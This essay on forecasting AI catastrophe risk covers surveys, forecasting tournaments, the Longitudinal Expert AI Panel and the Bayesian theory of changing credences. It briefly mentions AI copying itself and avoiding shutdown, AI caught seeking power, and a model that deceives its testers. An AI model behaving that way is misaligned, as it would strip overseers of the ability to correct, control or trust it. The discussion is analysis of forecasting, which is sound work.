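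AI Impacts ran a fourth edition of its survey of researchers in December 2024. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem was about 2054. An example of such a problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar award. The 2023 respondents had put a similar milestone 27 years away, or about 2050, so the median date had not moved any closer after another year of rapid progress. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

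### Does argument change minds?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagreed about such dangers could persuade one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants worked alone first, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally with access to another team's arguments. The institute gave prizes for good explanations. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, it rewarded participants on the long-range questions for predicting what others would say.

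The superforecasters and AI experts had not persuaded each other much by the end, and the gap between their estimates remained. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%, about eight times as high.

The tournament may have been a weak test of persuasion. It spread participants over 59 questions, and one superforecaster who took part thought discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, though it went on for nearly three months. The same forecaster found that many colleagues dismissed recent AI progress as the usual hype and could not be persuaded to look closely. Another participant said only about a third of the group joined the discussion at all. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they don't reflect any reaction to it.

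The follow-up was better timed and its participants were more committed. In April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, the institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI was a great danger and 11 who were concerned about it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

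The forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, using a narrower definition than Ord's. It covered only human extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, kept either the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year. It excluded futures in which people lived on comfortably under the control of machines.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each median moved towards the other by a fifth of its starting value, but the concerned group's was still about 170 times the sceptics' at the end. Debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4. They would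 presumably have reacted to that attention without ever meeting a sceptic.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute it partly to different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the record of more intelligent species, such as humans, driving less intelligent ones to extinction, and was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

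The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said such a demonstration would change their minds, which theoretical arguments had not done. Concerned participants would worry less if years went by without one. But the researchers calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical sceptic and concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

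Individual participants' estimates could move more than that average suggests. At least half the participants in each group had a question whose answer would change their estimate about as much as in these examples. A concerned participant who put the risk at 25% would drop to 6.2% if an event they thought 20% likely happened, and rise to 29.7% if it did not. A sceptic at 1% would rise to 3.4% or fall to 0.4%, depending on the answer. But the two groups mostly cared about different questions. The concerned group looked to alignment research, and the sceptics to lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Both sides can therefore revise a good deal by 2030 and still end up about as far apart as they began.

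Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. This is sensible if the peers have found something out, but it could also stop a whole group from changing its view, with each member waiting for the others to go first. A second round with the same 22 people would show whether the sceptics accept events such as the Hugging Face break-in as the demonstrations they asked for.

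### How wrong the forecasts of progress were

The tournament also included short-range questions, and in September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a comparison of those forecasts with what had happened. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the AI progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Superforecasters had put the probability of that at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.

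Neither group did well, but the experts did better. By Bayes' rule, a reader who had trusted both groups equally on the speed of AI would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by 8.6/2.3, or 3.7, after hearing about the gold medal, moving from 50% to 79% for the experts. That 79% doesn't carry straight over to the experts' 3% estimate for extinction, because a person can understand how fast machines are learning mathematics without any special knowledge of whether they will cause extinction.

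There seem to be no published data on whether the forecasters whose predictions of AI progress were furthest off later changed their estimates of catastrophe. Finding out would require comparing each person's errors about AI progress with the change in that person's probability of catastrophe. The nearest substitute is the nine superforecasters of 2023, who belonged to a group whose median rose by 0.02 percentage points. But they answered two years before the Olympiad result.

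More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd reviewed predictions covering the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did so by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and not by much, since the advances they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

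Todd included his own forecasts, made in August 2025 as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. He expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It actually scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He blames two errors. He placed his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but AI stayed on the faster one. He also misread test scores by overlooking that, on the kind of curve AI had been following, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

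Todd chose which predictions to examine, and he had argued in public that AI would advance quickly, so his selection isn't neutral. His review does include forecasts that held up. He and most others correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored a more systematic set of forecasts. In a survey run by the website AI Digest, 421 people had predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The respondents were not typical, since half expected that by 2030 machines could do everything better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction.

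| What they forecast | Level when they answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
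| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted test scores well but did poorly on what happened outside the tests. Their revenue forecast was wrong partly because it started from an out-of-date figure, but Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure would have brought the forecast only to about $19 billion.

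They also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from medium to high, its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or similar weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Many respondents had reasoned that models would struggle to invent new threats. Epoch AI thinks that was correct, but a model could also reach the high rating by giving real help to somebody with basic training. This mistake is more relevant to catastrophe than a mistake about mathematics because such help could lead to deaths.

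The last row of the table, on public concern, matters because three of the concerned participants in 2023 had lowered their estimates in response to attention from the public and policymakers. Two years later, people who shared many of their worries expected public concern to grow about fivefold, but it grew by roughly half. Anyone who had cut their P(doom) because they expected alarm to keep building therefore had a reason to raise it somewhat. However, the survey question is a crude measure, because somebody can be very worried about AI and still name the cost of living as the biggest problem.

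Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the whole survey as those who expected them later. So a year of results did little to show which group was right, even about how fast AI would advance.

### The same people, nine months apart

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was set up to avoid the main weakness of the AI Impacts surveys. Its organisers survey the same AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public every month, and can repeat a question to see whose answers have changed.

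A panel of forecasters revised its estimates in April and May 2026, when it returned to a question from its first survey in the summer of 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results. Panellists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale from the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society, up to level 10. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity, a technology of the century, is at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. Each panellist divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level for each person.

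Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06, as did the superforecasters', from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Most individuals changed little, with 74% staying within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rising by more than one point and 11% falling by more than one point.

Because the superforecasters revised their estimates more than the experts did, the gap between the two groups halved, from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. Months of organised argument in 2022 had not narrowed the gap anywhere near as much. The superforecasters may have been responding to their run of bad forecasts, but the panel's figures can't confirm this. On some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take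 a skilled person eight hours is 2028, while the experts' is 2030.

Both groups may still be underestimating how fast AI is advancing. They expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks of about three and a half hours at that success rate. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

*Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated the share of panellists who would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched events. An expert could be certain that progress will not be rapid and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it was. The institute corrected its full report after readers objected. Because the 23% is not a probability of rapid progress, it can't be compared directly with a later estimate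 of that probability.

### Faster is not the same as more dangerous

All of the panel's measured revisions from 2025 to 2026 concern how much AI will matter. Silver's scale doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones, so a technology can reach level 9 or 10 by curing diseases or by ending civilisation. In the same survey, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over twenty years to be somewhat or very positive. The panel's forecasts of catastrophe, which depend heavily on how fast AI advances, come from a separate survey in May and June 2026. Nobody can say whether the superforecasters who raised their expectations of AI also became more afraid of it until the organisers ask the same people the catastrophe questions again.

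The 2023 collaboration gives some idea of how loosely the two can be connected. Both groups thought that AI would very probably outdo people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics' median was 90% and the concerned group's 88%. If only AI that powerful could cause an existential catastrophe, then

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100 | powerful AI by 2100)

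For the sceptics, dividing 0.12% by 0.90 gives a probability of about 0.13% conditional on powerful AI by 2100. For the concerned group, dividing 20% by 0.88 gives about 23%. These figures are rough, because the medians for two questions may come from different people, but nearly all of the disagreement lies in this conditional probability. A sceptic who became certain of powerful AI by 2100 would only go from 0.12% to about 0.13%, so even one who admitted being badly wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad would have almost no reason to revise their estimate.

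The sceptics also thought AI was dangerous, but they expected most of the danger to lie centuries away. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups hardly differed on the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm, by extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics' 0.12% depended on a long delay between AI that outperforms people at most mental work and AI that takes over from them.

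Test scores and Olympiad medals are weak evidence of how long that delay will be, and evidence that AI is speeding up its own development would be much stronger. If a sceptic came to expect AI to take over from people in 2090 instead of 2450, a good part of the 30% would fall before the 2100 deadline. The 0.12% could then rise many times over, even if the sceptic's view of how dangerous AI would eventually be stayed the same.

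## What does probability theory require of changing beliefs?

The sceptics who put the risk at 0.12% in 2023 can ask, before seeing new evidence, how likely they are to end up at 1% or 10%, and their 0.12% estimate limits the answer. Probability theory restricts how people can expect their own credences to change, but it doesn't determine whether 0.12% or 20% is the better starting point.

### Today's credence as an average

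Suppose a person is about to learn exactly one of several things, E₁, E₂ and so on up to Eₙ, which between them cover every possibility. If a claim A is true, it is true together with exactly one of them. Adding up the probabilities of these combinations gives the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(E₁) × P(A | E₁) + P(E₂) × P(A | E₂) + … + P(Eₙ) × P(A | Eₙ)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule will have the credence P(A | E₁) after learning E₁, P(A | E₂) after learning E₂, and so on. Their credence in A today must equal the average of these possible later credences, each weighted by how likely they now think they are to learn that evidence. This requirement is called the martingale property, because a martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value.

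In the earlier example of a model that might deceive its testers, a person started with a credence of 5% in an AI catastrophe. They gave a 22% probability to a bad report, which would take them to 13.64%, and a 78% probability to a clean result, which would take them to 2.56%. The average is where they started:

0.22 × 13.64% + 0.78 × 2.56% = 5%

The property holds only for a single claim with a fixed outcome and deadline. AIRO's probability for "the next twelve months" can rise on a schedule because it covers a different period each time, but a probability of catastrophe by 2100 can't.

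Extinction complicates the average because nobody is left to hold a credence. Futures in which AI has killed everyone still have to be counted, with the forecaster's credence set at 100%, so the average over the futures in which the forecaster survives must be lower than today's credence. This is why, under a constant hazard, an estimate with a fixed deadline falls gradually as safe years pass. The probable small fall balances the improbable jump to 100%.

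### Expecting to become more worried

In 2023 Joe Carlsmith, whose own estimate had doubled by the previous year, published an essay about changes in belief that people can predict. He had noticed that when a company releases a model such as GPT-4, many people who had not worried about AI try it and become much more worried. This is reasonable if the model surprised them, but harder to justify if they expected such a model, since they could have taken it into account beforehand.

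Some people conclude that a good reasoner can never predict whether their credence will go up or down. Carlsmith shows that this is a mistake with an example about GPT-6, which was then years away. Someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the probability of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should be

0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%

This person is 80% sure that they will soon be more worried. But the likely change is a rise of 8 percentage points and the unlikely one is a fall of 32, so the average change is zero:

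0.80 × 8 − 0.20 × 32 = 0

Moving to 50% in advance would be wrong because it would ignore the one-in-five chance of good news. A person can therefore predict the direction of a change, but the average change they expect should be zero.

Carlsmith imagines a person who, while GPT-6 is only an idea, gives doom a probability of 20% if the model turns out to be scary smart and 10% if it doesn't. They think it is 80% likely to be scary smart, so their overall probability today is 18%. Then the model arrives, and they find that they are at 50%. Carlsmith thinks the error usually lies in the 50%. He compares such people to young men who go to war knowing that trenches are unpleasant and are still shocked by what they find there, because they had believed it in the abstract but not in their gut.

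He had made this mistake himself, and in the essay he gives the reason for his revision, which his 2022 note left out. His 2021 report gave a 65% chance that people would develop the relevant kind of AI by 2070. His overall estimate of 5% therefore implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe once such systems existed (0.05 / 0.65). On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that when he faced machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion, so he raised his overall estimate.

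People who consider doom unlikely should usually expect to become less worried, because evidence tends to move beliefs towards the truth. In the example of the deceptive model, the person's credence starts at 5% and later averages 9.2% in the worlds that end in catastrophe and 4.8% in the others. A sceptic who keeps becoming more worried should therefore suspect that their original estimate was wrong.

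There are exceptions. Katja Grace, who worked on the AI Impacts surveys, suggested this one to Carlsmith. A passenger on a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill, so the passenger's probability of dying is 8%. After a mile with no sign, it will be 10%. The passenger considers this rise 80% likely, even though they also expect to survive. Someone who thinks that AGI will probably arrive by 2070, and will probably be safe, is in a similar position. They should expect to worry more as AI advances, and then less once it has turned out to be harmless. But the passenger expects a rise only to 10%. If their probability is 50% after the first mile, either they have other alarming evidence or the 8% was wrong.

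### A bet that loses either way

The argument so far applies to people who update by Bayes' rule. Someone could plan to update differently, and the law of total probability alone doesn't show what is wrong with such a plan.

The best-known argument against it uses bets. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), David Lewis devised the argument and Paul Teller made it public in 1973. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together guarantee a loss. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) sets out the general recipe, which works on Carlsmith's careless forecaster. This forecaster is 80% sure that the next model will be alarming. They now say that the probability of doom would be 20% if it is, but on seeing an alarming model they would actually move to 50%. A bookmaker who knows this offers them three trades involving a ticket that pays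 $100 if doom comes.

| Trade | Forecaster's gain if the model is alarming | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Today, sells the ticket for $20, with the sale cancelled if the model is not alarming | +$20 | $0 |
| Today, makes a side bet on whether the model will be alarming | +$6 | −$24 |
| After an alarming launch, buys the ticket back for $50 | −$50 | $0 |
| Total | −$24 | −$24 |

The forecaster considers each trade fair when they make it. The ticket is worth $20 at a probability of 20% and $50 at 50%. The side bet is fair because an 80% chance of winning $6 balances a 20% chance of losing $24. Yet the forecaster loses $24 whatever happens. They have the ticket back before anyone learns whether doom is coming, so the bookmaker never has to collect a payout after a catastrophe.

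Let d be the probability of the evidence, n the credence that Bayes' rule prescribes after that evidence, and r the credence the person will adopt. If r is higher than n, the sure loss is d × (r − n) for each dollar the ticket pays, here 0.80 × (0.50 − 0.20), or 24 cents. If r is lower than n, the bookmaker reverses the trades, so a person is safe from this scheme only if r equals n.

Nobody has to bet, and a foolish bookmaker might take the wrong side and give the forecaster a sure gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* concludes that the problem with such credences can't be that they will lead to losses. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who pioneered these arguments, saw the sure loss as a symptom of inconsistency. On that reading, the forecaster's mistake is having plans that set two prices for the same ticket in the same circumstances.

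Another argument doesn't rely on bets. *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) describes someone who has 50% credence in a claim and is about to run an experiment that will move them to 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the result. All three are closer to 30% than to 50%, so 50% is already too high by the standards they intend to use. A person who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 50% and expects every possible outcome of next year's safety research to leave them at 30% or below is making the same mistake.

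### When to distrust a later self

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that people should treat their later selves as experts. He called his principle Reflection. In symbols, where C₀ is a person's credence now and C₁ their credence at some later time,

C₀(A | C₁(A) = r) = r

Reflection requires that, supposing a person will later believe A to degree r, they believe it to degree r now. Briggs explains that a person who obeys Reflection has a credence equal to their expected later credence, as the martingale property requires. But the derivation of that property assumed that the person would follow Bayes' rule. Reflection doesn't assume this, so it also requires people to trust later selves who have reasoned badly.

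Philosophers soon found cases where people should not adopt now the confidence they expect to have later. One involves an imaginary drug, LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. A person who knows they will take it tonight should not believe this afternoon that they can fly. In another, a diner eating spaghetti expects to forget the meal and remember only that they have spaghetti one evening in ten. Their credence that they ate spaghetti that night will then be 10%, but this gives them no reason to doubt it while they are eating. Carlsmith gives the everyday case of a person with a fear of flying who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. The critics' examples mostly resembled Ulysses, who expected to lose his judgement when he heard the sirens. Van Fraassen (1995) answered them without relying on the betting arguments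 he had used before.

These cases threaten the argument for Bayes' rule too, because van Fraassen's original defence of Reflection used the same kind of bets. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from the person who is about to take LSQ, even though that person seems perfectly sensible. Briggs replies that the bets reveal incoherent beliefs in a person who plans to depart from Bayes' rule, but only what Briggs calls self-doubt in the person who expects to take LSQ. Self-doubt is the suspicion that one's beliefs are or will be faulty, and it may be well founded.

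Briggs therefore limits Reflection to people who are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence. Hardly anybody is certain of that, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else:

C₀(A | C₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed what their evidence will support. For example, someone is 90% sure that a magician knows how a coin landed, and the magician is so eloquent that he will completely convince them of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 95% chance he is right, because even a guess is right half the time. D is then 5 percentage points, and the person's present confidence in heads, assuming they will later be certain of it, should be 95%.

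Forecasters can make the same correction for AI. Suppose someone expects to put the probability of catastrophe at 30% in the week after an alarming launch, and thinks 8 points of that will come from excitement. They should count that future as 22% when they work out today's probability. D can also be negative, since people get used to new machines quickly and may later feel calmer than the evidence warrants. Carlsmith usually trusts his later self, who will have seen more, but says this is a matter of judgement.

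Briggs also discusses a scientist at a small-town university who believes they have made a great discovery but knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reasons. Briggs holds that if the scientist expects true and fair evidence, they should become less confident now. Similarly, a reader who has just met a gripping argument that AI will kill everyone, or that it can't, should become less confident in its conclusion if they know that most readers later find good reasons to doubt it.

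### How far a small number can grow

The martingale property limits how likely a person can think it is that their credence will ever reach some multiple of its present size. Let p be the credence today, and let q be the probability that it will at some time reach k times p. Imagine that the person stops revising at the moment they first get there, and otherwise carries on to the end. No single revision changes the average, so their expected credence when they stop is still p. The futures in which they reached kp contribute at least q × kp to that average, and the other futures can't contribute less than zero. Therefore

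q × kp ≤ p, so q ≤ 1/k

Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% can give at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%. They can give exactly a 50% chance to reaching 2% only if their estimate falls to zero in every future where it doesn't reach 2%. The sceptics of 2023, whose estimate was 0.12%, could give at most a 12% chance to ever reaching 1%.

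The lower someone's probability of catastrophe, the more confident they must be that it will never rise to a given level. Carlsmith uses the example of the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million, which Thorstad later called too generous. Anyone who holds that estimate must be at least 99.99% sure that evidence will never raise it to 0.2%. The same limit applies to people who are almost certain of doom. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% leaves 0.01% for a good outcome, so he should think there is at most a 1% chance that his estimate will ever fall to 99%.

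There is a similar limit for a single event. If someone gives an event a probability of q, learning that it has happened can't raise their credence in doom from p to more than p/q. An advance they considered 80% likely can multiply their credence by at most 1.25, and one they considered more likely than not can't double it. If a sceptic expected a powerful new model and their P(doom) rises tenfold when it arrives, the model's ability alone can't justify the increase.

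Carlsmith applies this reasoning to people who say they will keep their probability of doom below 0.1% until the case for it has conventional academic support, such as a paper in *Nature*. Suppose such a person thinks there is a 10% chance of seeing such a paper within ten years, and that it would raise their probability to 2%. Their probability today should then be at least 10% of 2%, or 0.2%, which is twice their stated limit.

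### Measuring how much people move

These limits concern what a person expects before seeing the evidence. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin devised a test that an outsider can apply to credences people have already reported, without knowing what evidence those people saw.

They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a credence. They measure uncertainty by p × (1 − p), where p is the credence. This is the variance from the hard-or-easy model of alignment. For a person who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

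The proof takes one step. Let a credence move from p to a new value x that averages p. The average of (x − p)² is the average of x² minus p². Uncertainty falls from p − p² to x − x², and since x averages p, the average fall is also the average of x² minus p². In Carlsmith's example, the expected movement is

0.80 × 0.08² + 0.20 × 0.32² = 0.0256

Uncertainty starts at 0.42 × 0.58, or 0.2436. It will be 0.25 if the model is scary smart and 0.09 if it isn't, so its expected value is 0.2180. The expected drop is again 0.0256.

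If a question eventually resolves, the final uncertainty is zero, so the expected total movement of a credence that starts at p is p × (1 − p), or 0.09 for a credence that starts at 10%. Someone who learns the answer all at once has a 90% chance of falling to zero, a movement of 0.01, and a 10% chance of jumping to 100%, a movement of 0.81. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.09. Someone who learns gradually has the same expected total, although individual paths vary widely. For example, a credence that falls from 10% to zero one point at a time has a total movement of only 0.001.

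Because movement is never negative, a person who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of a total above 0.09 / 0.05, or 1.8. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 1.64. Reaching even 1.64 would take 164 moves of ten percentage points each, or one every month for more than thirteen years. A single forecaster of AI catastrophe will therefore almost never fail the test, and nobody can prove from a single record that someone moved too little.

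The test is much more powerful with many records. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, so it seems to be a habit. Prices on a large sports-betting exchange moved about as much as probability theory requires, once the researchers had removed very rapid changes.

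Excess movement in this sense is a tendency to drift back towards 50%. When a person goes from 10% to 50%, their movement is 0.16 and their uncertainty rises by 0.16. One such case doesn't show that the person overreacted, since they may have learned something alarming. If most people who started low moved towards 50%, it would suggest that they react too strongly to news about AI. Published P(doom)s can't show this, however, because people whose estimates jump are more likely to publish them. People who react to the same launch also aren't independent, so a thousand forecasters who all raise their estimates in the same week may amount to little more than one observation.

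*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) suggests why beliefs might move too much. In an experiment, and in data from betting and financial markets, people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Someone who reads about AI every day sees a lot of weak evidence, so they may revise their probability of catastrophe too much after each story and too little after the rare result that provides strong evidence.

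Carlsmith reports that his own concern, like that of many others, varies a good deal from day to day. Suppose that someone expects to swing between 20% and 30% and back ten times. The chance of getting from 20% to 30% is at most 20/30, or two thirds. To return to 20%, their credence that there will be no doom must rise from 70% to 80%, which has a probability of at most 70/80, or seven eighths. The probability of ten full swings is therefore at most

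(2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰ = 0.0046

or about half a percent. The movement test is much less sensitive here. Ten swings add up to a movement of 0.20, not far above the 0.16 that a person at 20% should expect by the time the question resolves.

Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, so they focus on different considerations on different days. If she is right, the 20% and 30% estimates each omit some of the evidence. A person who knows that their estimates vary like this should choose a number in between and keep it until they learn something new.

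### Errors that look predictable afterwards

Forecasters of AI progress have mostly erred in the same direction for years. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) shows why this may not prove that they broke the rule.

Between 1981 and 2019, professional forecasters in the United States overestimated the interest rate on three-month government debt a year ahead by an average of 0.7 percentage points. In simulations by Farmer and colleagues, forecasters who followed Bayes' rule exactly made the same kinds of errors, which economists have often taken as a sign of irrationality. The simulated forecasters didn't know how persistent changes in interest rates are. Their starting beliefs in 1951 put too little weight on lasting changes, which was reasonable after a long history of stable rates. After nearly 70 years they were still far from the truth, because one quarter's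 change in rates is very weak evidence about the long run. When they started with beliefs centred on the truth, most of these error patterns disappeared.

The simulated forecasters could not have exploited the pattern, because at every date they expected their future forecasts not to show it. The martingale property applies to what people expect given their starting beliefs, but it doesn't guarantee that their actual errors will balance out. Someone with unlucky starting beliefs can therefore revise upwards for decades without reasoning badly.

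A long run of revisions in one direction could be an honest mistake at the start followed by sound learning. This is a poor defence of forecasters who keep underestimating AI models' scores. Farmer and colleagues note that people learn quickly when a pattern repeats often. AI companies release several models a year, and the scores follow within weeks, so these forecasters have had plenty of chances to correct their view of the trend. It is a good defence of people forecasting whether very capable AI would be dangerous, because the scores carry little information about that question.

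### Possibilities and arguments that were missing

People can use Bayes' rule to redistribute their credence among possibilities they have already listed, but not to assign credence to one they had never considered. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to control an invasive cactus. She asks whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it doesn't occur to her that the moth might become a pest itself. When she thinks of this possibility, her credences have to change even though she has no new evidence.

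Steele and Stefánsson argue that no general rule determines how beliefs should change when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* supports this view, finding that the arguments for updating on new evidence all favour one rule, but favour several different rules when applied to new possibilities. Schipper (2025) describes a reasoner who may even drop their old starting beliefs when they become aware of something new. So a person whose P(doom) triples after they first think of some route to catastrophe has not necessarily broken any rule, because the bound on growth applied to the possibilities they already knew about.

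People can still expect to think of new possibilities, and Steele and Stefánsson argue that this expectation should obey something like Reflection. They imagine someone planning a day at the beach who gives 40% to sun, 40% to cloud and 20% to some other weather they can't name. If this person expects to give the unnamed weather a higher probability, on average, once they find out what it is, they should raise the 20% now. This doesn't apply if they expect their later judgement to be impaired, as with LSQ. A researcher with a row for "something else" in a model of AI risk can follow the same advice. If the routes to catastrophe that people have discovered so far usually looked more serious after closer study, the researcher should give that row more than a token 1%.

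Arguments cause a similar difficulty, because the standard theory describes a perfect reasoner, who would already know every logical truth and so never need an argument. Yet much of the revision in estimates of AI risk comes from working through arguments, as when Gowers read Yudkowsky and Soares's book or Carlsmith noticed that two of his own numbers didn't fit together.

A person can still use probability theory to plan, by asking before they read a book what they expect to believe at the end. If they are fairly sure the book will persuade them by good reasoning, they have grounds to change their belief before opening it. If they think it will persuade them by eloquence, they should discount the result. They cannot defend keeping their probability of catastrophe at 1% because they haven't read the arguments yet, while expecting those arguments to convince them.

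### When the old number was careless

Someone trying to follow these rules could revise too little. Suppose a person said 0.1% last year and now, after a frightening demonstration, feels that 10% is right. The bound on growth implies that they should have given such a rise at most a 1% chance, so they might settle for 0.5% to keep their record consistent. Carlsmith thinks it is better to say "oops" and adopt the number that now seems right, because the old one may have been much too low. He applies the same reasoning to his own increase from 5%, which he should have thought less than 50% likely.

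A calculation with invented numbers supports him. Suppose the person is 90% confident that they worked out the 0.1% carefully, and that a careful estimate has a 1% chance of rising a hundredfold while a careless one has a 20% chance. After the rise, the odds that the estimate was careful drop from 9:1 to 9:20, a probability of about 31%. The size of the jump is therefore evidence that the old estimate deserved little trust. It doesn't prove that the new one is sound, since the person could be overreacting to the demonstration. Only the evidence and arguments can settle whether the new estimate is sound or an overreaction.

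Carlsmith also warns against using the bound just to make someone look inconsistent. He imagines a questioner who demands the probability that the next president will be a potato. The person hastily answers one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. The questioner objects that a proper Bayesian would have given less than one chance in a billion to such a large revision. The arithmetic is right, but the person never had a considered credence of one in 10⁵⁰, and so had no plan for revising it. A very small P(doom) given in a hurried interview may not be a considered credence either. Before accusing someone of inconsistency, a critic should ask whether they ever thought about what would change their mind.

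## How much should a jump in AI capability move the estimate?

People can work out in advance what would change their minds by making conditional forecasts. Suppose someone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, and at 10% if AI advances rapidly over the next few years. If AI does advance rapidly, they should move to 10%, by Bayes' rule. Anyone who knows both figures can check whether they did, or whether they stayed at 5% or jumped to 40%. But 10% is right only if rapid progress is all they have learned, and it rarely is.

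In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast how probable an AI catastrophe would be if AI progress up to the end of 2030 were slow, and how probable if it were rapid. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) describes the scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In a moderate scenario, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in months or days and writes books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can help in any home or factory.

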